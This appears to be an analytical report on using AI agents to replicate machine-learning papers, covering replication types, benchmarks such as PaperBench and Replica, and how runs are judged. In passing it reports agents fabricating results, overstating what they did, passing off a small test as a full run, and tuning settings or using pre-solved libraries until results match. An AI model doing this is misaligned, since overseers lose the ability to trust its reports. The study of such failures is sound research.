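# Automated replication as a substitute for human verification of research claims

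## What replication tests and what human checking adds

In automated replication, an AI agent (a language model that can operate a computer) repeats a study's experiment or analysis and reports whether the claimed result holds. The agent reads the paper, fetches any code and data the authors released, runs the experiment and compares its result with the published one. Machine learning suits this practice better than most sciences do because its experiments are largely computer programs. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) similarly argues that autonomous systems have made their best-supported discoveries in mathematics and computing because machines can check results there, but not in physics, chemistry or biology.

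Interest in automated replication comes from the fact that AI systems now produce experimental results faster than people can check them. The AI developer Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that running an experiment now takes almost none of its staff's time, that human review of code has become a bottleneck, and that people are still better than AI at judging "which results to trust". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, and that its experimenters were each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. Conferences also have more papers to check. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) puts submissions to NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, at 21,575 in 2025, up from 9,467 in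 2020, though some of that growth predates AI agents that could do research.

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) calls the distance between scientific output and the ability to verify it the "verification gap", and projects that it could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. The projection deserves little weight because it assumes that scientific output will grow as fast as agents' maximum task length has been growing, and that human checking capacity will stay fixed. An agent that can work for twice as long does not necessarily produce twice as many findings. Still, it is hard to dispute that the gap will grow, and one possible remedy is to have AI systems re-run the experiments that other AI systems produce. How much this helps depends on what a successful repeat establishes, and an experiment can be repeated in more than one way.

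### Three ways to repeat an experiment

The literature has no settled terms for the different kinds of replication. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, reviewed 101 papers and found eight different concerns under that one label. For example, they would call it "replicability" when someone writes new code for an old experiment and runs it on the original data. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, call this a form of "reproducibility", and *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), the report on a 2019 NeurIPS programme, calls it a test of whether the work is "robust". The plainer terms re-running, re-implementation and replication with new data avoid this confusion.

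A small result can show how replication and human checking differ. SharpZO is a method for prompt tuning, which adapts a model that matches images with text to a new task by adjusting its prompt without changing the model itself. The SharpZO paper claims that the method improves prompt tuning using only forward passes, which means that it runs the model and uses its outputs without computing gradients. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that sorts papers by what their authors released, uses one result from the SharpZO paper as its running example. Given sixteen labelled examples of each category, the method correctly classifies 79.42% of the test images in EuroSAT, a public collection of satellite photographs.

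Re-running means executing the authors' own code on their own data. The replicator (the agent, or the agent and its human operator) installs the SharpZO code, downloads EuroSAT and checks whether the program prints a figure close to 79.42%. The figure may differ slightly because hardware and random seeds affect results. A match shows that the program produces the published number from that data, but not that the program is correct. If the code had scored the method on images it had already used for tuning, a re-run would return the same inflated figure. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) makes the general point that repeating the same code on the same data makes the same result likelier, but that result may still be wrong.

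In a re-implementation, the replicator writes its own version of SharpZO without using the authors' code. It works from the paper's description, fills in whatever is missing, and runs the new program on EuroSAT. Getting about 79% this way is stronger evidence than getting it from the authors' code, since two separately written programs would have to go wrong in the same direction. A result of 71% is harder to interpret, because either program might contain a bug or the paper might omit a setting that matters.

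Replication with new data tests the claim on different images, such as photographs from another satellite. The published 79.42% is no longer the target, so the replicator has to decide what the claim predicts for the new images, presumably that SharpZO still beats the other forward-pass methods. This kind of replication comes closest to answering what most readers want to know. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) explains that it matters in medicine because a result may depend on some unnoticed feature of how one hospital's data were produced, and then fail in use. Agents have attempted this kind of replication least. Of the eleven automated systems that Kohler and colleagues list, including their own, only one tests claims on new data.

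### What people found when they did it by hand

Replication by hand gives a baseline for judging agents and some idea of what a failure usually means. The best-known attempt is Raff's *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019). Raff tried to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the original code. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and he allowed some leeway in particular cases. For example, a 300-fold speed-up would be enough if the paper claimed a 700-fold one. By that standard, 162 papers (63.5%) passed.

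Raff did not record at the time why the other 93 failed. Looking back, he blames ambiguous notation, omitted steps, unstated gradients, and missing hyper-parameters (settings chosen before training starts). He rarely suspected that a result was false. His correspondence with authors supports this explanation. He contacted authors about 50 papers, and succeeded with 22 of the 26 for which he got a reply but only one of the other 24. He concedes that a reply may also have made him try harder, but the simplest explanation is that the missing details existed and were left out of the papers.

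His 63.5% success rate does not represent the whole field, because he did all the work himself, chose papers that interested him, and began with well-known algorithms for which he could consult lecture notes. He also never managed to reproduce a paper that needed a computing cluster, although he had access to one.

Having the original code makes a study much easier to reproduce. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) took 30 highly cited AI studies, dropped eight whose data or hardware they could not get, and spent up to forty hours on each of the rest. They reproduced half of those 22 at least in part, including 86% of the studies with both code and data available and 33% of those with only data. Shared code that was untidy or incomplete did little to prevent reproduction, but poorly documented data tended to make it fail.

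*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) has since applied those two percentages to estimate how many AI papers would reproduce. It used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences and found that the share of empirical papers offering both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. From this it estimates, without rerunning any experiments, that 64% of the 2024 papers would reproduce, up from 28% a decade before. The 2024 estimate multiplies the share of papers with code and data by 0.86 and the further 27% with data only by 0.33, then adds the results. The rise in sharing is solid, but the estimated reproduction rate is a guess, because the multipliers come from samples of seven and fifteen papers.

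Coakley and colleagues also say that nobody could measure reproducibility by hand in a field where five conferences publish 12,000 papers a year. At forty hours per paper, checking a year's papers would take about 480,000 hours, or 240 people working full time. That is a lot of work but not an absurd amount, since NeurIPS alone drew on more than 20,000 reviewers in 2025. Divided among them, it would take three extra working days each, not counting the cost of computing, and perhaps half of the attempts would end without a result. The case for agents therefore rests on the field not supplying this labour, although in principle it could.

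### Four jobs that human checkers do

Raff's evidence suggests that the first explanation to consider for a failed replication is a write-up with too little detail. A successful replication raises the question of which checks a reader can now skip. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* describes several people verifying one AI-assisted paper in different ways: one checks a lemma, another runs the code, a reading group notices that the baseline (the rival method used for comparison) isn't comparable, and a later team finds that the result holds only under narrower conditions. Verifying an experimental paper involves four jobs: confirming that someone ran the experiment, that the code matches the paper's description, that the design supports the conclusion, and that the stated conclusion is no stronger than the evidence allows.

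Checkers mostly assume that human authors ran the experiments they report, but they can't assume this of AI authors. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a case in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks and verification confirmed none. Replication addresses this problem indirectly, because if a fresh run gives the same number, it hardly matters whether the original run took place. But the replicator is also an agent reporting on its own work, so a person or another system has to confirm that it ran the experiment.

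Re-implementation tests whether the code matches the paper, but re-running doesn't, because a re-run never uses the paper's description of the method. Kohler and colleagues had agents rebuild the analyses of 48 social-science papers whose code people had already re-run successfully, and traced most of the agents' errors to incomplete descriptions of methods in the papers. A person can catch some mismatches without running anything, by comparing the paper with the released configuration file or model description. Among the 100 papers in *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe and colleagues came across seven where one of these gave a different setting from the paper.

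Replication is even less able to show whether a study was well designed. SharpZO claims an improvement, which can only be judged by comparing its 79.42% with the scores of rival methods that were tuned equally carefully. A replicator could reproduce the number exactly without learning whether it is an improvement. Raff and colleagues give the example of metric learning, a branch of machine learning concerned with measuring similarity. Papers in that field had introduced new network layers and optimisers alongside their new methods, so comparisons with older work made the methods look far better than they were. Re-running the code reproduces these inflated gains, and so does a faithful re-implementation, because the flaw is part of what the paper describes. Testing on new data would expose a result that depended on one test set, but the same unfair comparison can be repeated on the new data.

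A replicator that checks only numbers will pass an accurate number even if the sentence around it overstates the result. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, warns that language models tend to read signal into errors and to be over-optimistic about middling results. In one Anthropic study, agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers had closed 23%. Anthropic reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Re-running the original experiment could confirm the 97% but would not reveal that limit.

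| Job | Re-running | Re-implementation | Replication with new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone really ran the experiment | Mostly, if the replicator's own run is genuine | Mostly, on the same condition | Indirectly |
| The code does what the paper says | No | Yes, though a mismatch may be the replicator's bug | Only if the replicator also writes new code |
| The design supports the conclusion | No | Rarely | In part: exposes dependence on one dataset, may miss unfair comparisons |
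| The wording fits the evidence | No | No | In part: shows where the result stops holding |

### A weak claim and a strong one

People who propose automated replication as a substitute for human checking may mean either that it reduces how much people must check or that no person need check at all. The weaker claim could be true even if agents never got beyond the top two rows of the table, provided that their verdicts are right often enough and that reading a replicator's logs takes less time than doing the work oneself. For the stronger claim to be true, machines would also have to check the design and the wording, the replicator would have to avoid repeating the original's mistakes (two similar models may well agree and both be wrong), and something other than a person would have to establish that the replicator is reliable. An AI reviewer is the natural candidate for checking what re-running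 can't, but *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that automated reviews can read coherently and still miss decisive flaws in method.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic makes the strong claim. OpenAI says that people still judge which results to pursue. Anthropic expects people to move most of their effort into oversight and verification, even in a scenario where AI systems design their own successors. The strong claim is more likely to take hold gradually, in a laboratory where agents do three days of work for each day a human works and nobody has time to open the logs.

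There is little evidence so far on either claim for papers written entirely by AI systems. Salunkhe and colleagues describe MLReplicate, a benchmark that graded 45 manuscripts from six autonomous research systems. Its automated review accepted ten. Human reviewers then assessed those ten, and 59% of their reviews reported fabricated or unsupported claims. The benchmark did not check the experiments themselves.

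## How an agent turns a paper into a running experiment

An agent repeats an experiment much as a programmer would. It opens a file, runs a command, reads the output, and uses that to choose the next command. Getting from a paper to a verdict takes nine steps. Each step uses the results of the previous one, so an early mistake can reach the final report without causing a crash.

### From the paper to the report

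The agent first reads the paper's text, tables and figures and lists the claims that an experiment could confirm or contradict. It can easily miss claims that appear only in a figure, such as one curve staying above another, so Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, have their agent turn the pages into images and look at them. Agents also divide the same paper into claims in different ways. When Hans and Bilionis ran an agent on one paper about modelling physical systems three times, it listed 8, 8 and 25 items, because one run counted the panels of a composite figure separately.

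The agent chooses a target result from the list and sets a tolerance before it runs anything. For SharpZO, the target could be the 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, with a tolerance of one percentage point. This step goes wrong when the agent picks a number that is easy to obtain but does little to test the main claim, such as SharpZO's accuracy without the scores of competing methods.

The agent then follows the paper's links and references to collect the code and data, and lists what is missing. Missing data can force the agent to aim for a weaker target. One of the papers that Hans and Bilionis used describes a simulation of fluid flowing past a cylinder, but its materials omit the simulated data and the details of how the authors processed them, so the agent could check that its equations had the right form, but not that their coefficients agreed with the published ones.

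The agent next sets up the software environment, using the paper's notes on software versions and hardware, until the code starts. Packages may be missing, libraries may conflict, and the code may need more memory than the machine has. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that struggled with one paper's numerical library, JAX, and completed only three training attempts before its budget ran out. Another agent, working from different materials, rewrote the code for the PyTorch library, cut its memory use from 30.8 to 1.8 gigabytes, and trained 17 models. The rewrite got around the obstacle, but it made the work closer to a re-implementation than a re-run.

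In the fifth step, the agent writes or repairs code. When re-running a study, it fixes problems such as broken file paths and outdated function calls; when re-implementing one, it writes the whole program. The worst failures are programs that run without errors but test the wrong thing. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) asked agents to replicate a figure from the Voyager paper, which tests whether skills that an AI system learned during exploration carry over to new crafting tasks. The best attempt by Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, used a hand-written skill library that already contained solutions to the new tasks, so the experiment didn't test whether learned skills carry over.

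Before the full experiment, the agent tests the program on a fraction of the data, perhaps a few images from two of EuroSAT's categories, to confirm that it finishes and writes its results in the right place. This catches crashes using little computation, but misses problems that only appear at full scale, such as running out of memory or training that becomes unstable after many hours. An agent that is short of time may also report the small test as though it were the full experiment.

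The full run executes the tested program on the real data and produces numbers and logs. It can exceed the time limit, or training can fail to converge. Results can also vary by chance, so it is hard to tell from a single run whether a mismatch with the paper is a real failure to replicate. In one comparison by Falck and colleagues, an agent repeated each training run five times and reported the spread, while another ran each once and gave no measure of uncertainty.

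The agent then compares the new result with the target and gives a verdict, which depends heavily on the tolerance and on who or what does the grading. Finally it writes a report, which should state the verdict, every departure from the paper, and anything it couldn't test. Agents often overstate what they did. Hans and Bilionis found that an agent given only a prompt often stops after reproducing part of a paper, or treats its own description of progress as evidence. Three of the 30 replication runs that Liu and colleagues compared contained fabricated results.

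### The settings a paper leaves out

Most papers can't be turned into a program without some guessing, because many different programs fit the paper's description and a reader can't tell which one the authors ran. This problem is called underspecification. Liu and colleagues measured it using PaperBench, a benchmark for which experts broke machine-learning papers down into detailed requirements for reproducing them. Of 8,921 requirements across 23 papers, the papers fully specified only 45.4%. They were least complete on how to write the code, and missing hyper-parameters accounted for 26.2% of all the gaps. Raff could ask authors for missing details, but an agent usually has to guess.

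A simple example shows how much can depend on one guess. SINDy is a method for discovering the equations that govern a system from measurements of it. It fits a long list of candidate terms to the data, deletes every term whose coefficient is smaller than some cut-off, and fits the remaining terms again. Suppose a paper reports that this method recovered the equations of a damped oscillator, such as a swinging weight that gradually comes to rest, but leaves out the cut-off. The published equations are:

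x′ = −0.1x + 2y

y′ = −2x − 0.1y

Here x and y describe the state of the oscillator, and x′ and y′ are their rates of change. The terms with a 2 make the system swing back and forth, and the terms with −0.1 gradually shrink the swings, to about 14% of their original size after 20 units of time.

One agent guesses a cut-off of 0.05. All four coefficients are larger than that in absolute value, so the method keeps them and returns the published equations, and the agent reports a match. A second agent guesses 0.2. The method now deletes both −0.1 terms and returns roughly x′ = 2y and y′ = −2x, which describe an oscillator with no damping, so the agent reports that the method failed to find the damping. Both agents did what the paper described, but if the authors used 0.05, the second agent was wrong to report a failure.

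The first agent's match can also mislead, depending on how the agent chose its cut-off of 0.05. An agent that knows the published equations can try different cut-offs until one produces them. This shows that some cut-off recovers the equations, but not that the method can do its intended job of finding equations nobody knows yet. A scientist looking for unknown equations would have no way of telling which cut-off to trust.

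Omitted details also have large effects in real replications. In three runs by Hans and Bilionis, an agent estimated the same coefficient of Burgers' equation, a standard model of fluid flow, with errors of 7.3%, 0.14% and 0.014%. The original paper reports errors below 5% for such estimates on clean data, so the first run would have failed to replicate it and the other two would have passed. The paper doesn't give the random seeds or the data points sampled for training. The three runs differed in several choices at once, so it isn't clear which caused the spread.

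### Paper-replication

Hans and Bilionis built a workflow called Paper-replication that makes an agent record its guesses and prevents it from declaring success without evidence. It is a "skill", a set of instructions and small programs that an existing coding agent loads before it starts. In their tests, the agent was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4. The agent received each paper's source files and any data the paper provided or referred to, but it could not use the authors' code, so every run was a re-implementation.

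The agent first lists its targets, the results or claims it must reproduce. Before judging any output, it writes an acceptance rule for each target. The rule is a tolerance if the target is a number, or a list of features that must appear if the target is a pattern, such as the shape of a trajectory. When the paper omits a detail, the agent records the question, the assumption it made, how it tested that assumption, and the evidence for its final choice.

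The agent then works on one target at a time. To mark a target as matched, it needs a complete bundle of evidence, which Hans and Bilionis write as E = (ŷ, R, P, C, G):

- ŷ is the new result.
- R is a record of the run that produced it, including the command, the times and any errors.
- P links the result to the code, settings and random seed, and to the passages in the paper that justify them.
- C is the comparison with the published result under the acceptance rule.
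- G records where the result appears in the final report.

Separate programs check that all five parts exist and are consistent. They also compare digital fingerprints of the agent's figures with those in the paper, which exposes direct copies but not altered ones. Even if the agent says it has finished, the replication counts as complete only when every target is matched, no target is still open, all the checks pass, and the report exists as a PDF.

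Hans and Bilionis ran the workflow three times on each of four papers. All twelve runs passed the gate, and the agent matched all 158 of the targets it had listed. For two of the papers, it listed the same number of targets in every run (8 and 20). For a third, it listed 9, 9 and 15, and the number varied even more for the paper on modelling physical systems. The total of 158 therefore depends partly on how finely the agent happened to divide each paper into targets.

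The perfect score also depends on rules that the agent wrote for itself. The checking programs can confirm only that the agent followed its rules, not that the rules were strict enough. When Hans and Bilionis applied fixed thresholds to the results they could measure numerically, 37 of 39 passed. The agent had marked the other two as matched, although one had an error of 4.8% against a threshold of 1% and the other had 16.4% against 10%. The agent was also inconsistent about what kind of evidence a claim needed. For one paper, it chose the same type of rule in all three runs for only 5 of 11 claims.

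A more basic problem is that the gate opens only when every target matches. A run can end with a documented failure, but the workflow then leaves it marked as incomplete, and Hans and Bilionis queued ten follow-up prompts telling the agent to continue until every target matched. An agent that may choose the missing settings, has the published answer, and is told to continue until its results match will tend to find settings that produce a match. This does little harm if the paper is right, but it could produce a false match if the paper is wrong. The study can't show how often that would happen, because it used four established papers and included no claims known to be false. It also didn't test the same agent without the workflow, so it doesn't measure how much the workflow helps.

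The agent's records are still useful to anyone checking the work, because it can't overwrite its failed attempts. Across the twelve runs, it replaced 25 earlier executions with corrected ones. On one paper, the first run needed 71 executions, 11 of which it later replaced, while the other two runs needed 12 each and replaced none. A reader can examine those 11 to judge whether the agent was fixing bugs or searching for the published answer.

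### Faraday

Hans and Bilionis left the model as it was and added rules around it. Falck and colleagues, at the company Inherent, instead trained a model to make better decisions about replication. Their agent, Faraday, started as Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). It directs a separate coding agent, Codex running GPT-5.5, which they believe is more than a hundred times larger. Faraday decides what to investigate, gives Codex a task and a deadline, reads a transcript of what Codex did, and then accepts the work or sends new instructions. It can also run several copies of Codex at once.

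To train and test Faraday, Falck and colleagues built Replica, a collection of 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. For each task, a language model found a figure showing results and removed it from the paper. The agent gets the paper without the figure, internet access, one-seventh of an Nvidia H200 processor, and 60 minutes to produce the figure by running an experiment. Many of the original experiments would take more than an hour on that hardware, so besides guessing at details the paper left out, the agent often has to design a smaller experiment that still tests the same claim.

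Faraday trained on 242 of the tasks, all from machine-learning papers. The other 68, from papers that apply AI to the sciences, were kept for testing. Training used reinforcement learning, and for each update Faraday attempted ten tasks eight times each. An LLM judge, which could see the original figure, scored every attempt on how well it matched the figure, whether it supported the claim, whether it really tested what the paper describes, how well it used the available computing, and whether the agent had been honest. The update then made Faraday more likely to repeat decisions from attempts that scored better than others on the same task, and less likely to repeat decisions from those that scored worse.

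An attempt can involve many decisions, and a single score doesn't show which ones mattered, so the judge also divided the credit among the agent's turns. When Falck and colleagues removed this per-turn credit late in training, performance collapsed after about 50 updates.

The judge scored Faraday higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the 68 test tasks. Faraday's average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Falck and colleagues also improved GPT-5.5's instructions automatically over 24 rounds, but this barely narrowed the gap, so Faraday's advantage probably comes from its training rather than a better prompt.

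However, Faraday's makers also built the test on which it leads. They chose the papers, designed the judge, and trained Faraday, but not its rivals, on that judge's scores. Faraday was tested on papers from other fields, so it can't have memorised the tasks, but it may still have learned what this judge scores highly. Human experts preferred its work to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases, but Falck and colleagues had picked cases where the judge already gave Faraday a large lead. They say the result doesn't show which agent people would prefer on average.

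Faraday is also better suited to exploring a paper's claim than to deciding whether it is true. When its makers showed four of the replications to the original authors, one praised a "nice and clever toy task design", but another comment was that "the problem selected is probably too easy". A method can work on a toy problem and fail on the one in the paper, or the reverse. Falck and colleagues report that Faraday failed to replicate several results they are confident are sound, and they don't treat any of its failures as evidence against the original research.

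### Agent-Native Research Artifacts

Guessing would matter less if authors published the missing details in the first place. Liu and colleagues propose replacing the paper with a package of files written for agents, which they call an Agent-Native Research Artifact. Agents could still turn the package into an ordinary paper for human readers. It has four parts:

- the reasoning, which lists each claim, what would disprove it, and which experiment tests it
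- the code, with the software versions, hardware, random seeds and an explanation of every setting
- a history of the project, including failed experiments and abandoned ideas
- the evidence, meaning the raw results and logs

Each claim links to the code that tests it and the results that support it. The results are in a separate folder, so a conference could withhold them from the replicating agent. The agent then couldn't copy the expected numbers into its report or adjust a missing setting until it got the published answer.

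Researchers might not want to write all this down, so Liu and colleagues designed two tools to do it for them. One runs at the end of each working session and extracts decisions, results and dead ends from the researcher's conversation with a coding agent. The other converts existing papers and their code into the new format, but it can't recover settings that are missing from both.

Liu and colleagues compared the converted packages with the ordinary papers and any accompanying code. Agents correctly answered 93.7% of 450 questions about the research with the package and 72.4% without it. The gap was widest on questions about failed attempts, at 81.4% versus 15.7%. The gain was smaller when agents had to run experiments. On 150 tasks from 15 papers, the success rate, weighted toward harder tasks, rose from 57.4% to 64.4%. Agents did better with the package on eight papers, equally well on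 five, and worse on two.

These comparisons give the package an advantage, because it drew on more than the paper and the code. For the replication tasks, the conversion tool also used PaperBench's expert requirements, which spell out settings that the papers omit, and the judge graded the agents on requirements of the same kind. For the questions about failed attempts, the tool used records of earlier agents' work that agents without the package never saw. The results therefore show that agents do better when given the missing information, but not that the format itself helps or that authors would supply equally good information on their own.

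Even with that advantage, agents with the package scored only seven percentage points higher on replication tasks. The agents without it had the authors' code, which would have filled many of the same gaps. But agents with the package still missed about a third of the weighted score, which suggests that agents also fail at carrying out experiments even when they have the details.

A fuller package also makes a replication less independent. An agent that takes its settings and core code from the authors has less to guess, but its work is closer to a re-run, so a matching result is weaker evidence for the paper's claim. Liu and colleagues saw a related effect when they asked agents to improve on earlier work. On two of five tasks, the agent with the project's history kept to approaches recorded there and did worse than an agent without that history.

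## How a run is judged to match the published result

Once an agent has a result, either the agent or a separate judge must decide whether it matches the published one. They can use a numerical tolerance, a rubric that splits the replication into many small sub-tasks, or a judgement about whether the paper's conclusion still holds. These methods can give different verdicts on the same run. Suppose a paper reports that its image classifier labels 79.4% of test images correctly, and that the best rival method labels 77.4% correctly. One replicator gets 76.0% for the new method and 73.8% for the rival. Both numbers fall outside a tolerance of one percentage point, but the new method still wins by about the same margin. Another replicator gets 79.0% and 79.2%. If only the new method's score has to match, this run passes, even though the new method no longer beats the rival.

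### Tolerances and chance

A tolerance has to allow for random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, such as the order in which it sees its training data. Two honest runs of the same program with different seeds usually give slightly different scores. To see whether two sets of runs differ by more than chance, a replicator can compare the difference between their means with the standard error of that difference:

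SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

The standard error of the difference between the two mean scores is √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations across seeds and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of seeds. Suppose the authors ran five seeds and got a mean of 79.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, while the replicator ran four and got 77.9% with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The standard error is √(2.25/5 + 4/4), or about 1.2 points, so the 1.5-point gap between the means is only 1.25 standard errors. With so few seeds, the gap would have to reach about 2.5 standard errors, or 3 points, to be significant at the usual 5% level. Under a one-point tolerance, the replication would be judged a failure, which the data don't support.

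A replicator that is short of computing time may run only one seed. It then has no standard deviation of its own and has to use the paper's, which is 1.5 points. The standard error rises to about 1.6, and any single score between roughly 74.8% and 84.0% is compatible with the published mean. The rival's 77.4% is well inside that range, so a single run with that score would be equally consistent with the paper's claim and with the new method being no better than the old one.

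Running both methods and measuring the gap between them is more informative. The table below uses an assumed standard deviation of 1.5 points for each method's scores. The replicator accepts the claim if it measures a gap of at least one point, half the published improvement. The chance of a wrong verdict is the same whether the claim is false (the real gap is zero) or true (the real gap is two points).

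| Seeds per method | Standard error of the gap | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 points | 32% |
| 5 | 0.9 points | 15% |
| 10 | 0.7 points | 7% |
| 20 | 0.5 points | 2% |

So with one seed per method, a worthless method passes about a third of the time. Forty runs reduce the error to 2%, which is practical for a small classifier but not for a model that takes a week to train.

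It is better to derive the tolerance for a match from the claim (half the improvement, for instance) and then work out how many seeds are needed to measure a difference of that size. Counting a replication as a match whenever it doesn't differ significantly from the original makes it easier for weak replications to pass, because running fewer seeds increases the standard error and makes a significant difference harder to find.

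### PaperBench

Unlike a single tolerance, a rubric can describe a partial success, such as an agent that wrote the method correctly but ran out of time for training. The most detailed published example is *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI benchmark that Liu and colleagues used to measure how much papers leave out. It uses 20 papers chosen for spotlight or oral presentation at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues wrote a rubric for each paper with one of its authors, and the 20 rubrics contain 8,316 individually gradable items. The team excluded papers that needed several machines, closed models or new data from people, so the set is easier to replicate than the field as a whole.

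The agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors. It is not allowed to see the rubric or use the authors' code. It has to write a program from scratch, including one script that reproduces the paper's results. The graders then copy the program to a fresh machine, run the script, and pass the code and outputs to an LLM judge.

Each rubric is a tree. At the top is the whole replication, below it are the paper's main contributions, and the branches divide until they reach items small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. The judge marks each of these final items, the leaves, as 1 or 0. Every item above them then gets the weighted average of the items directly beneath it:

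S = (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

The weights reflect how much each item matters to the paper, not how hard it is. Suppose a simplified rubric has a code branch with a weight of 2 and execution and results branches with weights of 1 each. An agent passes three of four equally weighted code items, one of two equally weighted execution items and none of the result items. The branches score 0.75, 0.5 and 0, so the attempt scores (2 × 0.75 + 0.5 + 0) / 4, or 50%, even though the agent reproduced none of the results.

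Real scores in 2025 followed a similar pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had the highest average score in the main test at launch, at 21.0%, and earned almost all of it by writing code.

| What the item tests | Number of items | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best human attempts (three papers) | Judge's agreement with human graders (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code looks correct | 3,674 | 35.4% | 72.4% | 0.72 |
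| The code ran | 4,076 | 1.8% | 20.4% | 0.82 |
| The result matches | 566 | 0.7% | 8.9% | 0.94 |

The human scores come from eight people who held or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. Three of them attempted each paper, and Starace and colleagues kept the best attempt. On three papers, these attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for OpenAI's model o1. This comparison somewhat favors the humans, because it uses the best of their three attempts but a typical attempt by the model. The model's score mostly stopped rising after the first hour. It stayed ahead for several hours, but the humans had overtaken it by the end of the first day. Even the best human attempts rarely matched the published results, so a low score on the items that check for a match doesn't suggest that the papers were wrong.

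Starace and colleagues used a language model as the judge because an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt by hand. The model they chose, OpenAI's o3-mini, cost about $66 per attempt. They tested it against human grades for replications of five papers, and it reached an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that human graders also passed with the share of the human graders' passes that the judge found. The judge did best when it only had to compare numbers, and worst when it had to tell whether code does what the paper describes.

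The judge's overall accuracy was also 83%, so it got about one item in six wrong. Many of those errors cancel out in a score averaged over hundreds of items, but not in a verdict on one claim. The agents' inconsistency creates a similar problem. In one set-up, o3-mini scored 68.0%, 54.2% and 14.4% in three attempts at the same paper. Claude's average over all 20 papers, by contrast, had a standard error of only 0.8 points. PaperBench can therefore rank agents fairly precisely, even though the score from a single attempt at one paper is unreliable.

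### What developers report in 2026

PaperBench scores have risen a lot since 2025, but the highest ones come from PaperBench Code-Dev, an easier and cheaper variant that Starace and colleagues also released. It keeps only the grading items about code, and the judge reads the agent's program, but nobody runs it. In 2025, o1 scored 43.4% on this variant.

Qwen, Alibaba's model-building team, published a table of PaperBench scores in August 2026. It gives 93.0% for the team's own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The table is headed "PaperBench", but according to a note beneath it, the scores are for Code-Dev, which is a different test from the one that produced the original 21.0%. Comparing them with o1's 43.4% is fairer but still loose, because Qwen used a different judge (Claude Opus 4.6) and a different agent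 set-up.

The rise is probably too large for a change of judge to explain all of it. Current agents clearly write much better replication code than those of early 2025. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the papers and rubrics, though, since the papers date from 2024 and the rubrics have been public since 2025. Starace and colleagues warned that later models might have learned solutions in training.

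A high Code-Dev score is also weak evidence that the programs would reproduce the published results. For o1, scores on Code-Dev and the full benchmark had a correlation of only 0.48. On the line that Starace and colleagues fitted to those scores, 93% on Code-Dev would correspond to about 47% on the full benchmark, but the line is a poor basis for a forecast because it was fitted to one much weaker model.

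Qwen's table has no scores for the full benchmark. OpenAI created PaperBench, but its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety report published with the model) doesn't include it among the four tests of AI self-improvement. Those tests cover changes to OpenAI's own code, machine-learning competitions, and debugging and diagnosing problems in its research, and none of them requires a model to replicate a paper.

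### One dataset, twelve answers

A judge can also ignore the exact numbers and check whether the paper's conclusion still holds. Some PaperBench items do this. One passes if removing a certain term from a forecasting method lowers its average score in every set-up, by any amount. Raff judged similarly when he accepted a smaller speed-up than a paper claimed. A conclusion can hold despite changes of seed, hardware and scale that would keep the numbers from matching. But a vaguely worded conclusion will hold under almost any result, and two judges who word the same claim differently can reach contradictory verdicts. It helps to write down beforehand what result would count against the claim.

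A run can confirm a paper's main conclusion without reproducing its numbers. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had agents try to reproduce *The Poor Old Heart of the Milky Way*, a 2022 paper by Rix and colleagues about stars that contain few heavy elements. Every run confirmed the main finding, that these stars are concentrated toward the centre of the galaxy. But the runs did not reproduce the paper's numbers, including its estimate of how widely the stars are spread, about 2.7 kiloparsecs (roughly 8,800 light years).

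The paper's description left three choices open: which stars to include, whether to leave out the part of the sky near the galaxy's plane, and whether to correct a known bias in the distance measurements. Wang and colleagues found three reasonable options for the first choice and two for each of the others, which makes 12 possible analyses. All 12 ran without an error, but their estimates ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one was about 2.70.

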